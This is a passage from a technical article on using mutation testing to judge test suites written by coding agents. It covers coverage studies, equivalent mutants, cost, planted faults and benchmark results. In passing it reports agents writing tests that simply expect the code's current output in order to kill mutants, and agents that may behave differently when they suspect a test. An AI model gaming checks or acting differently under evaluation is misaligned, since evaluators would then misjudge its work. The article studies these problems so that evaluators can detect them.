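The result also depends on which mutants are counted. Suppose suite A runs 50% of a program and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are evenly spread, A kills 40% of all mutants and B kills 42%. B has the higher total because it runs more code, but A more thoroughly checks the code it runs. At a fixed suite size, coverage was moderately correlated with the share of all mutants killed, but only weakly with the share killed in the code that the tests ran. Some correlation with the total is inevitable, since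 a test can't kill a mutant in code it never runs. The weak correlation is therefore the relevant one for judging whether an agent has checked the code it covered.

At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). Across test suites from many open-source projects, statement coverage was the best predictor of mutant kills, and adding suite size to their model did not improve the prediction. But they compared different projects, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites for the same project. Tests that run 90% of one project's code will usually kill more mutants than tests that run 20% of another's, but this is little help in comparing two suites that both run 90% of the same program.

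Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on a reply to the dispute, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that holding suite size constant is itself misleading. Developers don't aim for a certain number of tests, and a single test may run a few instructions or millions. Coverage and size are also so closely linked that holding size constant removes much of the variation in coverage, which weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection whatever their true relationship is.

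They also object to studies that measure whether a suite finds one particular bug, because the correlation can't reach 1 when the outcome is yes or no. In one example, 23 of the 6,068 tests expose the bug. A suite made of a random tenth of the tests misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%, so 91% of the suites find the bug. Even a perfect relationship could then give a correlation of only 0.56. This objection doesn't apply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of mutants killed.

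For a fairer comparison, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues built suites one test at a time for 231 real bugs, keeping a test only if it covered something new or killed a new mutant. They compared each suite with a random one of the same size. Selecting tests by coverage beat random selection, and worked at least as well as selecting them by mutants until the suite had covered everything it could. After that, coverage could no longer help select tests, but the remaining mutants could still be used to find useful ones. Using coverage first and then mutants worked best.

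Coverage is therefore useful for finding untested code, but it reveals little about the quality of tests that already cover nearly everything, as suites written by language models often do. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports line coverage close to 100% but widely varying mutation scores, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the two. Suites with more assertions tended to score slightly lower.

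The most direct evidence on model-written tests comes from Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They collected 101,123 tests by eleven models, most of them from 2025, for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, models with higher average branch coverage also detected more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. Mutation score predicted bug detection equally well. But among suites by the same model, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was usually below 0.2. Coverage may help someone choose between models, though the evidence for this is only 13 data points. It hardly helps them decide which of one agent's test suites to trust.

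### Running a mutation test

A mutation test has five steps.

1. **Run the tests on the unchanged program and drop any that fail.** A test that fails already can't show that it has detected a mutant. Rahman and colleagues run everything twice and keep only the tests that pass and behave identically both times, because a test that fails at random would seem to kill mutants.
2. **Generate the mutants.** A tool applies simple rules wherever they fit, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement. How closely these changes resemble real mistakes is a separate question.
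3. **Run the remaining tests on each mutant.** This needs a time limit, because a small change can make a loop run forever. The evaluator also has to decide whether a timeout counts as a kill.
4. **Count the kills.**
5. **Inspect the survivors.** Each survivor reveals either a gap in the tests or a mutant that no test could kill.

If K is the number of mutants killed, M the number generated and E the number that behave exactly like the original program, then

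mutation score = K / (M − E).

The table compares three sets of tests on eight mutants of the refund function. The first set is the agent's own. The second uses the same days but asserts the exact refunds of 100, 50 and 0. The third adds tests for the exact refund at days 30, 31 and 60.

| Change to the function | At least zero | Exact values | Exact values, three more days |
|---|---|---|---|
| `days <= 30` becomes `days < 30` | survives | survives | killed at day 30 |
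| `days <= 60` becomes `days < 60` | survives | survives | killed at day 60 |
| `days <= 30` becomes `days <= 31` | survives | survives | killed at day 31 |
| `days <= 30` becomes `days > 30` | survives | killed | killed |
| `days <= 60` becomes `days > 60` | survives | killed | killed |
| `price / 2` becomes `price * 2` | survives | killed | killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | survives | killed | killed |
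| `return price` becomes `return None` | killed | killed | killed |
| **Mutation score** | **1/8 (12.5%)** | **5/8 (62.5%)** | **8/8 (100%)** |

The agent's tests kill only the last mutant. `None` is Python's marker for "no value", and the program crashes when a test compares it with zero. Any assertion that treated the refund as a number would also have killed this mutant. When Schuler and Zeller deleted 75% of the assertions in their seven projects, the mutation score fell by only 14% on average, while checked coverage fell by 23%. Crashes may also explain why the mutation score fell so little.

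With exact values, the three survivors all involve the limits of 30 and 60 days, which tells the agent where to add tests. Each new day kills exactly one of them. The next table compares the mutation score with the other measures and includes a version of the tests with no assertions at all:

| Tests | Line and branch coverage | Checked coverage | Branch reversals detected | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
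| Days 10, 45, 90, no assertions | 100% | 0% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Days 10, 45, 90, at least zero | 100% | 100% | 0 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| Days 10, 45, 90, exact values | 100% | 100% | 4 of 4 | 5 of 8 |
| Days 30, 31, 60 added, exact values | 100% | 100% | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |

Only the mutation score distinguishes all four. Reversing a decision is such a drastic change that even a test far from the limit can detect it, so the branch reversals don't reveal the gaps at days 30, 31 and 60.

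A surviving mutant can also point to a bug already in the program. The security firm Trail of Bits gives an example in *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch*. During an audit of Arkis, a blockchain protocol, the firm's tool disabled a line that copied a value from the user's request, and no test failed. The engineers investigated and found that the program used this value without validating it, which could have let attackers drain funds.

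### Why a mutant survives

Lecture slides from George Mason University list four conditions for a fault to become visible. The test has to reach the fault, the fault has to put the program into an incorrect state, that state has to affect the output, and the tester has to observe the incorrect part of the output. In an automated test, the last condition requires an assertion that compares that part with its expected value.

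The mutant that changes `days <= 60` to `days < 60` can survive at any of these points:

| Test | What happens on the mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price 100, day 10, expects 100 | The function returns before it reaches the changed line. | survives |
| Price 100, day 45, expects 50 | The changed line runs, but 45 is below 60 in either version. | survives |
| Price 0, day 60, expects 0 | The condition is wrongly false, but half of nothing is still nothing. | survives |
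| Price 100, day 60, expects at least 0 | The function returns 0 instead of 50, and the assertion accepts both. | survives |
| Price 100, day 60, expects 50 | The function returns 0 and the assertion fails. | killed |

A stronger assertion would fix only the test that expects at least 0. The three tests above it already check for exact values and need a different input.

Both problems are common. Of the surviving mutants that Rahman and colleagues studied, 53% never changed the path of any test because the inputs didn't trigger the change. The other 47% did change the path, but no test failed. The researchers also examined 22 reversed outcomes that the tests had missed. Half needed a new input rather than a stronger assertion, and about a third made no difference to the program's results. The sample is small, but it suggests that telling an agent to write more assertions would often not help.

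One of their examples is a method that decides whether two intervals touch without overlapping. Its test tries one pair that touches and one that overlaps. If a fault makes the method treat the overlapping pair as touching, the method still gives the right answer, because it then rejects the pair for overlapping. A test with two intervals far apart exposes the fault but covers no new branch outcome. An agent working from the coverage report alone would therefore have no reason to add that test.

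Compared with code controlled by a checked outcome, code controlled by an outcome whose reversal went undetected was 12.4 to 54.7 percentage points more likely to contain a separate planted fault that the tests missed.

### Mutants that no test can kill

Suppose the tool also changes `days <= 30` to `days < 31`. If the shop counts whole days, the two conditions are true for the same inputs, so the mutant is *equivalent* to the original and no test can kill it. If the function accepted fractions, a test with a return after 30.5 days could kill it. Whether a mutant is equivalent therefore depends on which inputs the program has to handle.

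With this ninth mutant, the complete set of tests scores 8/9, or 89%, if the evaluator counts the mutant, and 100% if the evaluator recognises it as equivalent. No program can make this decision correctly in every case, as Inozemtseva and Holmes point out, so someone has to inspect the surviving mutants or accept some error. They treated every mutant that the developers' full test suite missed as equivalent, which was 35% of the mutants in one project. This works for comparing parts of a suite with each other, but not for grading an agent's complete suite, which would score 100% by definition.

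Automatic tools miss some equivalent mutants and wrongly flag others as equivalent. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) compared language models with older methods on C and Java programs. Language models did better on average, but an older method was the most precise on the C programs, and even there 17% of the mutants it flagged as equivalent were not. The method that found the largest share of the equivalent mutants, 84%, was wrong about 31% of those it flagged. An evaluator who deletes every flagged mutant will delete some that reveal real gaps in the tests, which inflates the score. Reporting K/M as well is safer because it can err only by being too low.

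Equivalent mutants matter less when several agents write tests for the same program. They lower each agent's K/M by the same factor, so they don't change the ranking. If each agent tests its own code, the number of equivalent mutants can differ, and so can the factor.

Some mutants can be killed only by tests that aren't worth writing. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), which describes Google's system, gives the example of a list that initially reserves space for 64 items and a mutant that reserves space for 16. A test could detect the difference, but it would also fail whenever somebody changed the initial size, which has no bearing on what the program is supposed to do. Google's developers at first judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive, meaning either equivalent or of this kind. Over six years, the company used their feedback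 to write rules for skipping code such as logging statements, and the productive share rose from 15% to 89%. Without such rules, a low mutation score may partly reflect an agent's sensible decision not to test log messages.

### What a run costs

If the tool runs every test on every mutant, the total time is the number of mutants multiplied by the running time of the test suite. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* gives the example of a five-minute test suite and 1,000 mutants, which would take 83 hours to run. Google has about two billion lines of code and can't compute a mutation score for all of it.

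Some ways to save time don't change the score. Coverage data shows which tests reach each line, so the tool can run only those tests and count a mutant as a survivor if no test reaches it. It can also stop at the first failure, since one failing test is enough to kill a mutant. If the relevant tests took 15 seconds per mutant on average, the 83 hours would drop to about four. Trail of Bits recommends a similar two-phase approach, running fast, targeted tests first and then the full suite only on the mutants that survive.

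Running mutants in parallel also saves time, but Barnes warns that the changes can interfere with each other if they share a copy of the code, so each run needs its own working copy.

Other ways to reduce computation change what the result means. Google mutates only lines that a developer has just changed and that at least one test covers. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) reports that the system generates only one mutant per line. The system then shows the developer only some of the surviving mutants during code review and computes no overall score. Mutating only the changed lines also suits an agent that edits an existing project, because the agent isn't responsible for old gaps in the tests elsewhere. But an evaluator who leaves out uncovered lines doesn't penalize an agent for new code it never tested, and so should report coverage next to the score.

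Trail of Bits' tools start with severe changes, such as disabling a whole line, and skip subtler changes to that line if no test fails. This finds the worst gaps quickly, but it leaves out mutants that would probably have survived, so the score isn't comparable with one from a full run.

A random sample of mutants is usually the better choice for comparing agents because the full score can still be estimated from it. Running 100 of the 1,000 mutants would take about 8 hours instead of 83, and the estimate would have a margin of error that depends on the sample size.

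### When the code is already wrong

Suppose the shop's policy gives a full refund for 14 days, but the agent misread it as 30 and used 30 in both the code and the tests' expected values. All six exact tests pass and kill all eight mutants, yet the shop refunds too much for every return from day 15 to day 30. A mutation score measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code, not whether the expected values are right.

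The tests would even hinder a repair. If somebody corrected the limit to 14, the function would return 50 at day 30, and the test that checks for 100 would fail. An agent that trusted its tests might then change the limit back.

The first step of the procedure, dropping tests that fail on the unchanged program, can also hide the bug. Suppose a colleague who knows the policy adds a test that expects 50 at day 20. The agent's function returns 100, so the test fails and the evaluator drops it. The remaining tests still score 100%. Zhao and colleagues left mutation scores out of their analysis of buggy code because the procedure removes exactly the tests that find the bug. Coverage was no substitute, because it correlated only weakly with bug detection in every comparison where the models wrote their tests from buggy code. An evaluator should therefore read the failing tests before dropping them.

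Models do write tests that protect existing bugs. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), a companion study by the same researchers, defines a *misguided test* as one that passes on the buggy version of a program and fails on the corrected one. One of its examples is a Java method that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. The buggy version returned false when the two were stored as different types, even if both contained "abc". A model that saw the buggy code wrote a test asserting that they were unequal, but when it saw the corrected code, it asserted that they were equal.

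Showing models the buggy code made misguided tests more common overall and tests that exposed the bug rarer. Most of the tests that passed on the buggy versions also passed on the corrected ones, since a bug usually affects only some inputs, so passing on buggy code doesn't by itself make a test misguided. In the refund example, five of the six tests are right under either policy, and only the day-30 test is misguided.

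As a remedy, the researchers had the model describe what the code was meant to do and then write tests from the description alone. This reduced misguided tests and exposed more bugs, but it worked well only when they removed the code from the request entirely. Such a description can't recover every requirement. A model can infer the purpose of a text-comparison method from its name, but nothing in the refund function suggests 14 days, so the agent would have to go back to the policy.

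A good description of the intended behaviour may not be enough for tests to catch most faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) examined tests for code that language models had written. Even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, the corrected test suites detected at most about 30% of the faults.

Asking an agent to kill every surviving mutant can make the problem worse. Trail of Bits warns that an uncritical agent may write tests that expect whatever the code currently does. For example, when the mutant `days < 30` survives, the agent can run the function at day 30, get 100, and write a test that expects 100, which kills the mutant but creates the misguided test.

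An evaluator who has a trusted version of the program can catch this by using that version in the first step instead of the agent's code. On a refund function with the correct limit of 14 days, the colleague's test at day 20 passes and the agent's test at day 30 fails. The share of an agent's tests that fail on the trusted version measures how often the agent's expected values are wrong, and the mutation score of the remaining tests measures how many faults they can detect.

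## Choosing faults that resemble real mistakes

The six exact tests of the refund function kill all eight mutants, but all six tests use a price of 100. If the agent had written `price // 2`, which rounds down to a whole number in Python, the tests would still pass, even though a customer who returned an item worth 25 after 45 days would get 12 instead of 12.50. A mutation score covers only planted faults, so its usefulness depends on how closely those faults resemble the mistakes agents make.

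Evaluators can get their faults from five sources:

| Source | Example in the refund function | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | `days <= 60` becomes `days < 60` | Cheap and repeatable | Many of the faults are trivial |
| A language model | The second limit becomes `30 + 60`, as if the 60 days began after the first 30 | Can imitate a misunderstanding | Some faults are duplicates or don't run |
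| A list of requirements | `return 0` becomes `return price / 2`, so refunds never end | A survivor identifies the unprotected requirement | Misses requirements that nobody listed |
| Gaps in existing tests | `price / 2` becomes `price // 2` | Finds weaknesses quickly | Can't fairly grade the tests it was aimed at |
| The project's own history | An old bug that counted days from the order instead of the delivery | Somebody really made the mistake | Scarce, and the agent may know the fix |

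### Why small faults might stand in for larger ones

Most mutants are tiny changes, while real bugs can involve whole algorithms. The case for using mutants anyway depends on two assumptions, which *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) sets out formally.

The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that people who understand a task write programs that are correct or nearly correct. Let f be the function that a program P should compute, and P* the function it actually computes. Under the hypothesis, either P* = f, or some program Q close to P has Q* = f.

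Suppose a tester has a set of inputs D on which P gives the right answers. Suppose also that every program close to P either behaves exactly like P or gives a different answer on at least one input in D. If P were wrong, the correct program would be close to P but behave differently, so it would give a different answer somewhere in D. But P is right on all of D, so the two can't disagree there, and P must be correct.

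The second assumption, the *coupling effect*, is needed because a program has far too many neighbours to try them all. It is the idea that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978, *Hints on Test Data Selection*). The refund test at day 90 kills the mutant that returns 1 instead of 0, and it would also fail if the agent had counted the 60 days from the end of the first 30. But the `price // 2` mistake passes tests that kill all eight mutants, so the effect is only a tendency.

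Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, in which each rule lists the actions to take for a combination of yes-or-no conditions. If tests kill every mutant made by changing one "don't care" entry to yes or no, they also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. The proof requires each rule to have a different set of actions. Without that restriction, they found a table for which eight inputs kill all the mutants but fail to distinguish it from a different table. For ordinary programs, researchers have to measure the strength of the coupling effect by experiment.

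The argument also depends on the tester knowing the right answers on D, so it doesn't cover cases like the misread 14-day limit.

### Do mutants behave like real bugs?

Early evidence came from very few programs. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded that mutants are similar to real faults, whereas faults that people plant by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. But only one of their programs, about 5,900 lines of C, contained real faults, and a later study of the same program found only a weak correlation.

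Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real bugs from five Java programs. For each bug, they took the developers' tests from before and after the fix and built pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that exposed the bug. They then generated 230,000 mutants to check whether adding that test also killed more mutants, as it should if mutants are good substitutes for real bugs.

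It did so for 73% of the bugs. The effect was small when the new test ran no additional code, with about two more mutants killed on average. The remaining 95 bugs are more informative for anyone choosing faults:

- For 32 of them, better rules could have produced a suitable mutant. One bug, for example, searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last.
- For the other 63, or about 17% of all the bugs, the researchers saw no obvious rule that would work. In 37 of these, the algorithm itself was wrong. Another program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, although in computer arithmetic the product of two nonzero numbers can come out as zero.

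The researchers also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 182 of the 194 bugs they could analyse, suites that found the bug killed significantly more mutants than suites that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

However, larger test suites tend to find more bugs and kill more mutants, which could explain some of the correlation between mutation score and bug detection. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) examined how much it explains, using about 300 real bugs in C and Java programs, including many of the same Java bugs. For each bug, they drew 10,000 random suites of varying sizes and 10,000 more at each of several fixed sizes. Most correlations between mutation score and detection of the bug were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, and between about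 0.05 and 0.20 when it was fixed.

High scores were still useful. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% of test suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. The difference in how often they found the bug was statistically significant for 138 of 231 Java bugs and 59 of 68 C bugs. In those cases, the high-scoring suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to find the bug for Java and 46 for C.

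The weak correlations may come from the large number of mutants that have nothing to do with a given bug. To measure resemblance, the researchers used the Ochiai coefficient. If A is the set of tests that kill a mutant and B is the set that expose the bug, the coefficient is

|A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|).

The similarity score between a mutant and a bug is 1 if the same tests detect both and 0 if no test detects both. If nine tests detect the mutant, four detect the bug and three detect both, the score is 3/√(9 × 4), or 0.5. Only about 1% of mutants scored above 0.5, but half of the bugs had at least one mutant that scored 0.9 or more. Good substitutes usually exist, but they are mixed in with hundreds of irrelevant mutants.

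The objection that Chen, Gopinath and colleagues raised to fixed-size comparisons, described earlier, applies here because a suite either finds a particular bug or misses it. With suites a tenth the size of the full test pool, the highest possible correlation was below 0.1 for 15% of the Java bugs. For one bug that only a single test exposed, fixing the size raised the correlation from 0.39 to between 0.57 and 0.70, which is hard to explain if size alone produced the original correlation.

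Their own experiment supports the use of mutants. They shortened test suites that found a bug, keeping only enough tests to preserve either the coverage or the mutant kills. Most suites that preserved the kills still found the bug, while those that preserved only coverage often missed it.

They also propose a simpler measure of resemblance, *probabilistic coupling*, the share of a mutant's killing tests that also expose the bug. In the example above, it is three out of nine, or 0.33. An evaluator with a list of a project's past bugs could use this measure to keep the most relevant mutants and drop many others. A small difference between two agents' scores on unselected mutants is weak evidence about which agent would catch a particular bug.

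### Faults written by language models

A language model can write faults that no simple rule would produce, such as a plausible misreading of a policy. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) lists three ways to judge whether such faults resemble real bugs: whether the tests that expose a bug also kill the mutants, what share of the mutants is coupled to real bugs, and how high the mutants' Ochiai coefficients are.

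By such measures, model-written mutants resemble real bugs more closely than rule-based ones do, but the match is still far from perfect. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), they detected significantly more real bugs. Their average Ochiai coefficient ranged from 0.18 to 0.60, depending heavily on the model and method, which is below the study's threshold of 0.8 for calling a set of mutants highly similar to a bug. The best method also produced more duplicates and more mutants that failed to compile than rule-based tools did.

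Even a good generator produces many irrelevant faults. *LLMorpheus* (2024) describes an experiment with µBERT, an earlier tool that masks parts of a program and has a language model fill them in. µBERT produced mutants that closely matched most of 45 known security flaws, but those mutants made up only 1.17% of all the mutants that tests could kill.

#### Aiming at gaps in the tests

Models can also look for faults that existing tests miss. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave five models a short Python problem, its correct solution and a few basic tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. A much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the result was a bug. The researchers compared these *test-aware* mutants with ones the same models wrote without seeing the tests, and with mutants from mutmut, a rule-based tool.

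The table shows the share of mutants that passed the basic tests but failed at least one hidden test. The model is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best.

| Method | HumanEval (164 problems) | MBPP (378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the basic tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Model doesn't see them | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

One of the researchers examined the 65 test-aware mutants that had also passed every hidden test and found that 49 were real bugs and only nine were equivalent to the original. Test-aware mutants can also take less time per useful fault. On HumanEval, mutmut took 54.0 seconds per verified fault and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took 36.6, although the model took about 12 times as long per mutant.

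The programs were short, self-contained functions with only three to eight basic tests each on average, so the success rate could be much lower on a large project with thorough tests. The experiment also measured whether the faults got past the tests, not whether people or agents would make them. The test-aware mutants failed about the same share of the hidden tests as the other mutants, so they were no subtler.

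If an evaluator selects mutants that pass agent A's tests and then uses them to grade agents A and B, A is at a disadvantage because its tests have already missed those mutants. It is fairer to select mutants that pass a separate set of basic tests and then run both agents' tests on them.

#### Aiming at one requirement

Antithesis's *Why we taught agents to break distributed safety properties* (2026) starts from the requirements instead. The company, which sells software testing, had agents infer which properties should always hold in rqlite, a database that runs on several machines. For example, a confirmed write must survive the failure of the machine in charge. For each property, an agent then planted bugs that should violate it, to see whether the tests would detect them.

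The tests eventually caught such a bug for 11 of 13 properties. The agents had up to five attempts at each property, so this is not a detection rate. But the results are easy to act on, because each missed bug is tied to a named requirement and Antithesis records whether the tests never ran the faulty code or ran it without detecting the bug. One of the two missed properties was that a confirmed write survives if the whole cluster is killed.

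### Do agents make the same mistakes as people?

People made the bugs in the studies by Just, Papadakis and their colleagues, so we can't assume the 73% figure applies to agents. The figure also comes from mature, well-tested projects, and only from bugs that somebody noticed and fixed.

One reason to expect a difference is that an agent can write fluent code for the wrong task, as Kimi K3 did in one of the finite element runs described earlier. If agents often choose the wrong algorithm, a disproportionate share of their mistakes will be the kind that ordinary mutants represent worst. But agents also make boundary errors and leave out special cases, and mutants imitate both well. The finite element runs don't show whether agents make a different mix of mistakes from human programmers, because they cover one specialised kind of program and include no human comparison.

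An evaluator could use the design from Just and colleagues to test whether mutants represent agents' mistakes as well as they represent human bugs. The evaluator would collect programs that agents got wrong, correct each one with as few changes as possible, and add a test that exposes the mistake. The next step would be to measure what share of these tests also kill mutants that the existing tests missed, and compare it with the share for human bugs in similar programs.

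The same collection would supply realistic faults for later evaluations, but building it takes work. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate bug fixes and kept the 357 that they could reproduce and separate from unrelated changes. The evaluator should also collect mistakes from several agents, since an agent's own mistakes may be unusually easy or hard for it to find.

### Who should choose the faults

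People who write tests are poorly placed to choose the faults used to judge those tests, because they tend to think of faults they have already guarded against. Xu and Tao (2026) demonstrated this on their own test suite in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*.

Their suite tests the part of a chat program that rebuilds a conversation from incoming events, which can arrive twice, late or out of order. They first validated it in the usual way, by running it on one correct program and one full of defects. The correct program passed all 11 checks and the defective one failed eight, so the suite appeared to work.

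They then removed only the code that recognises repeated events by their ID. This mutant passed all 11 checks, including two written for repeated events, because the program also rejects any event with an out-of-date sequence number. This second safeguard caught every repeat in the tests. The defective program lacked both safeguards, so it had not revealed this gap in the tests.

Xu and Tao added a twelfth check to close the gap, froze the suite, and recorded its digital fingerprint to prove that they made no later changes. They then obtained ten new faults from an outside reader who knew what the system did and the titles of the checks but had not seen the test inputs. The suite caught five of the ten faults.

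To find out why the others survived, they ran each mutant alongside the correct program and compared the two after every step:

| Surviving fault | Why the checks missed it |
|---|---|
| Ignores capital letters when comparing conversation IDs | Never triggered: no two IDs differed only in capitals |
| Lets an update with the same version number undo a finished status | Never triggered: the outdated update always had a lower number |
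| Lets a late acknowledgement overwrite a more detailed status | Never triggered: no acknowledgement arrived late |
| Remembers only the most recent event when looking for repeats | Changed the internal state, but no event was repeated after a different one |
| Looks for repeats only among message events | Changed the internal state, but no other kind of event was repeated |

No assertion could have caught the first three with the existing inputs, because the faulty and correct programs behaved identically. For the last two, either an assertion about the internal state or a new input would have worked.

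Xu and Tao predicted which kind of input would expose each surviving fault, then added five inputs and reused the existing assertions. The new checks caught all five, as predicted, which confirms the diagnosis. But the resulting score of ten out of ten doesn't fairly estimate how the suite would do on new faults, because they designed the inputs around these five.

Five out of ten isn't an estimate of everyday performance either. The reader was trying to get faults past the suite, and Andrews and colleagues' finding on hand-planted faults suggests that such faults may be harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. The experiment covers only one small, artificial system, but it shows how badly people can misjudge their own test suite when they choose the faults themselves.

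Evaluations of agents therefore need *held-out faults*, which are planted faults of a kind that the agent was not trained on and the author of the tests did not choose. An agent that writes the tests shouldn't also write or select the mutants, and a second copy of the same model may overlook the same kinds of fault. The evaluator should save the agent's tests before anyone runs them against the faults. Reporting results separately for each source of faults also helps, because a combined average for random mutants and faults chosen by an adversary depends mostly on how many of each the evaluator included.

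### Faults that give themselves away

An agent that has to review or extend faulty code may recognise a planted fault by signs that a real mistake would not have. Its detection rate would then overstate how well it checks ordinary work. This problem doesn't arise when an evaluator runs the agent's finished tests on hidden mutants, because the agent never sees the faults.

| Giveaway | Example | Remedy |
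|---|---|---|
| Odd style | An unexplained special case for a price of 137 | Prohibit arbitrary constants, and format faulty and clean code the same way |
| Unlikely placement | Exactly one fault per task, always in the main file | Vary the number and location of the faults |
| Version history | The latest change replaces a single operator | Create a new history that already contains the fault, and delete backups and compiled copies |
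| Familiar code | The agent remembers the original from a public project | Use private or newly written code |

Kiele and colleagues addressed the first problem by instructing the models not to use "magic numbers", complete rewrites or obvious crashes, and to make sure the bug affected valid inputs. They did not test whether a reader could still tell the resulting bugs from natural mistakes.

An evaluator can test whether planted faults resemble real bugs by showing pairs of programs to a separate model, one with a planted fault and one with a real bug of similar size, and asking which fault was planted. Both programs should be faulty, because telling a faulty program from a correct one is the skill that the evaluation is meant to measure. With 100 pairs, anything from about 40 to 60 correct answers is consistent with guessing. A much higher score means the planted faults have recognisable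 features, and the model's explanations may help identify those features.

An agent may also suspect it is being tested because of the task as a whole, for instance if the company has an invented name or the folder contains only the files needed for the task. Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested or about planted bugs will find some cases, but an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it. *Clean controls*, which are the same tasks without the planted fault, help reveal an agent that assumes every task contains a fault, because it will report faults that don't exist.

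The evaluator can estimate how much suspicion could matter by telling a random half of the agents that the code may contain planted faults and giving the other half the ordinary request. Suppose the informed agents find 70% of the faults and the others find 40%, with equally few false alarms. The agents can then find many faults that they don't normally look for, and even 40% may overstate their usual rate if some of the uninformed agents guessed that it was a test.

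## What mutation tests show about coding agents

Coding agents write tests that mostly accept correct programs but also accept many faulty ones. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding evidence. It gave six agents the written specification of an application and asked each for a complete test suite. The agents didn't have the application itself, so they had to work out the correct behavior from the specification, as developers of entirely new software must. The test suites written by the best agent, Claude Opus 5, killed 55.5% of the mutants.

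### Test suites from a specification alone

TestSuiteBench covers 165 open-source command-line programs in Rust, Go, C and C++, including the database SQLite and the search tool ripgrep. The median program has about 7,000 lines of code and 679 reference tests. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write a specification of every behaviour that the reference tests check. To find gaps in it, they had agents write programs and tests from the specification, traced each failure to its cause, and corrected the specification until fewer than 5% of the failing tests were due to it. The median specification has 5,635 words in 23 sections.

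Each mutant breaks one requirement. An algorithm selects up to six reference tests for each section of the specification, and an agent changes the program so that one of those tests should fail while all the others still pass. The researchers keep the three most precise mutants per section and have an agent narrow them further. They discard any mutant that passes its intended test or fails more than 20% of the other tests. This leaves an average of 74 mutants per program, 73% of which fail exactly one reference test.

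These mutants are much harder to kill than most of those in the refund example. The mutant that returned `None` wouldn't qualify, because almost any test would kill it. But a perfect score is possible, because each TestSuiteBench mutant is killed by at least one reference test, so none is equivalent to the original.

The researchers told the agents that their tests would undergo mutation testing and should cover every documented behaviour. The researchers ran each finished suite three times on the correct program and dropped tests that failed or gave inconsistent results. The table lists the share that passed this step as "valid tests". Each agent also wrote a program from the same specification, and the fourth column gives the share of reference tests that this program passed.

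| Model | Mutants killed | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by its own program | Cost per test suite | Minutes per test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 | 37.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 | 19.0 |
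| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 | 4.0 |

On average, 88% of the tests were valid, and the agents' own programs passed 82% of the reference tests. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The newest models in the comparison date from September 2026, so later models may do better.

Human developers would probably show part of the gap between building and testing too. One general line of code can satisfy a requirement for every input, while tests have to try the risky inputs one by one, such as the 30-day and 60-day limits in the refund function. The program's score also counts every reference test, including easy ones, whereas the mutation score counts only faults chosen because few tests catch them. TestSuiteBench has no score for human testers, so it can't show how large the gap normally is.

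A random half of the reference tests gives a rough baseline. It would kill about half of the mutants that only one reference test can kill, and at least three quarters of the others. Since the first group makes up 73% of all mutants, the total would be between 57% and 64%. Opus did slightly worse than this with suites nearly as large as the full reference suites. The comparison favours the reference tests, because the researchers built the mutants around them.

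A coding agent also wrote the reference tests, which came from an earlier benchmark. That agent could run the correct program and start from the project's own tests, and people then audited the result. The low scores therefore apply to agents that start from a specification, and agents may still be able to write thorough suites under other conditions.

### Why so many mutants survived

An unclear specification might have led agents to avoid tests whose expected results they couldn't be sure of. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct program as well as the specification, so it could run the program to get the right answer for any input. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. For Sol at least, uncertainty about expected results was not the main obstacle.

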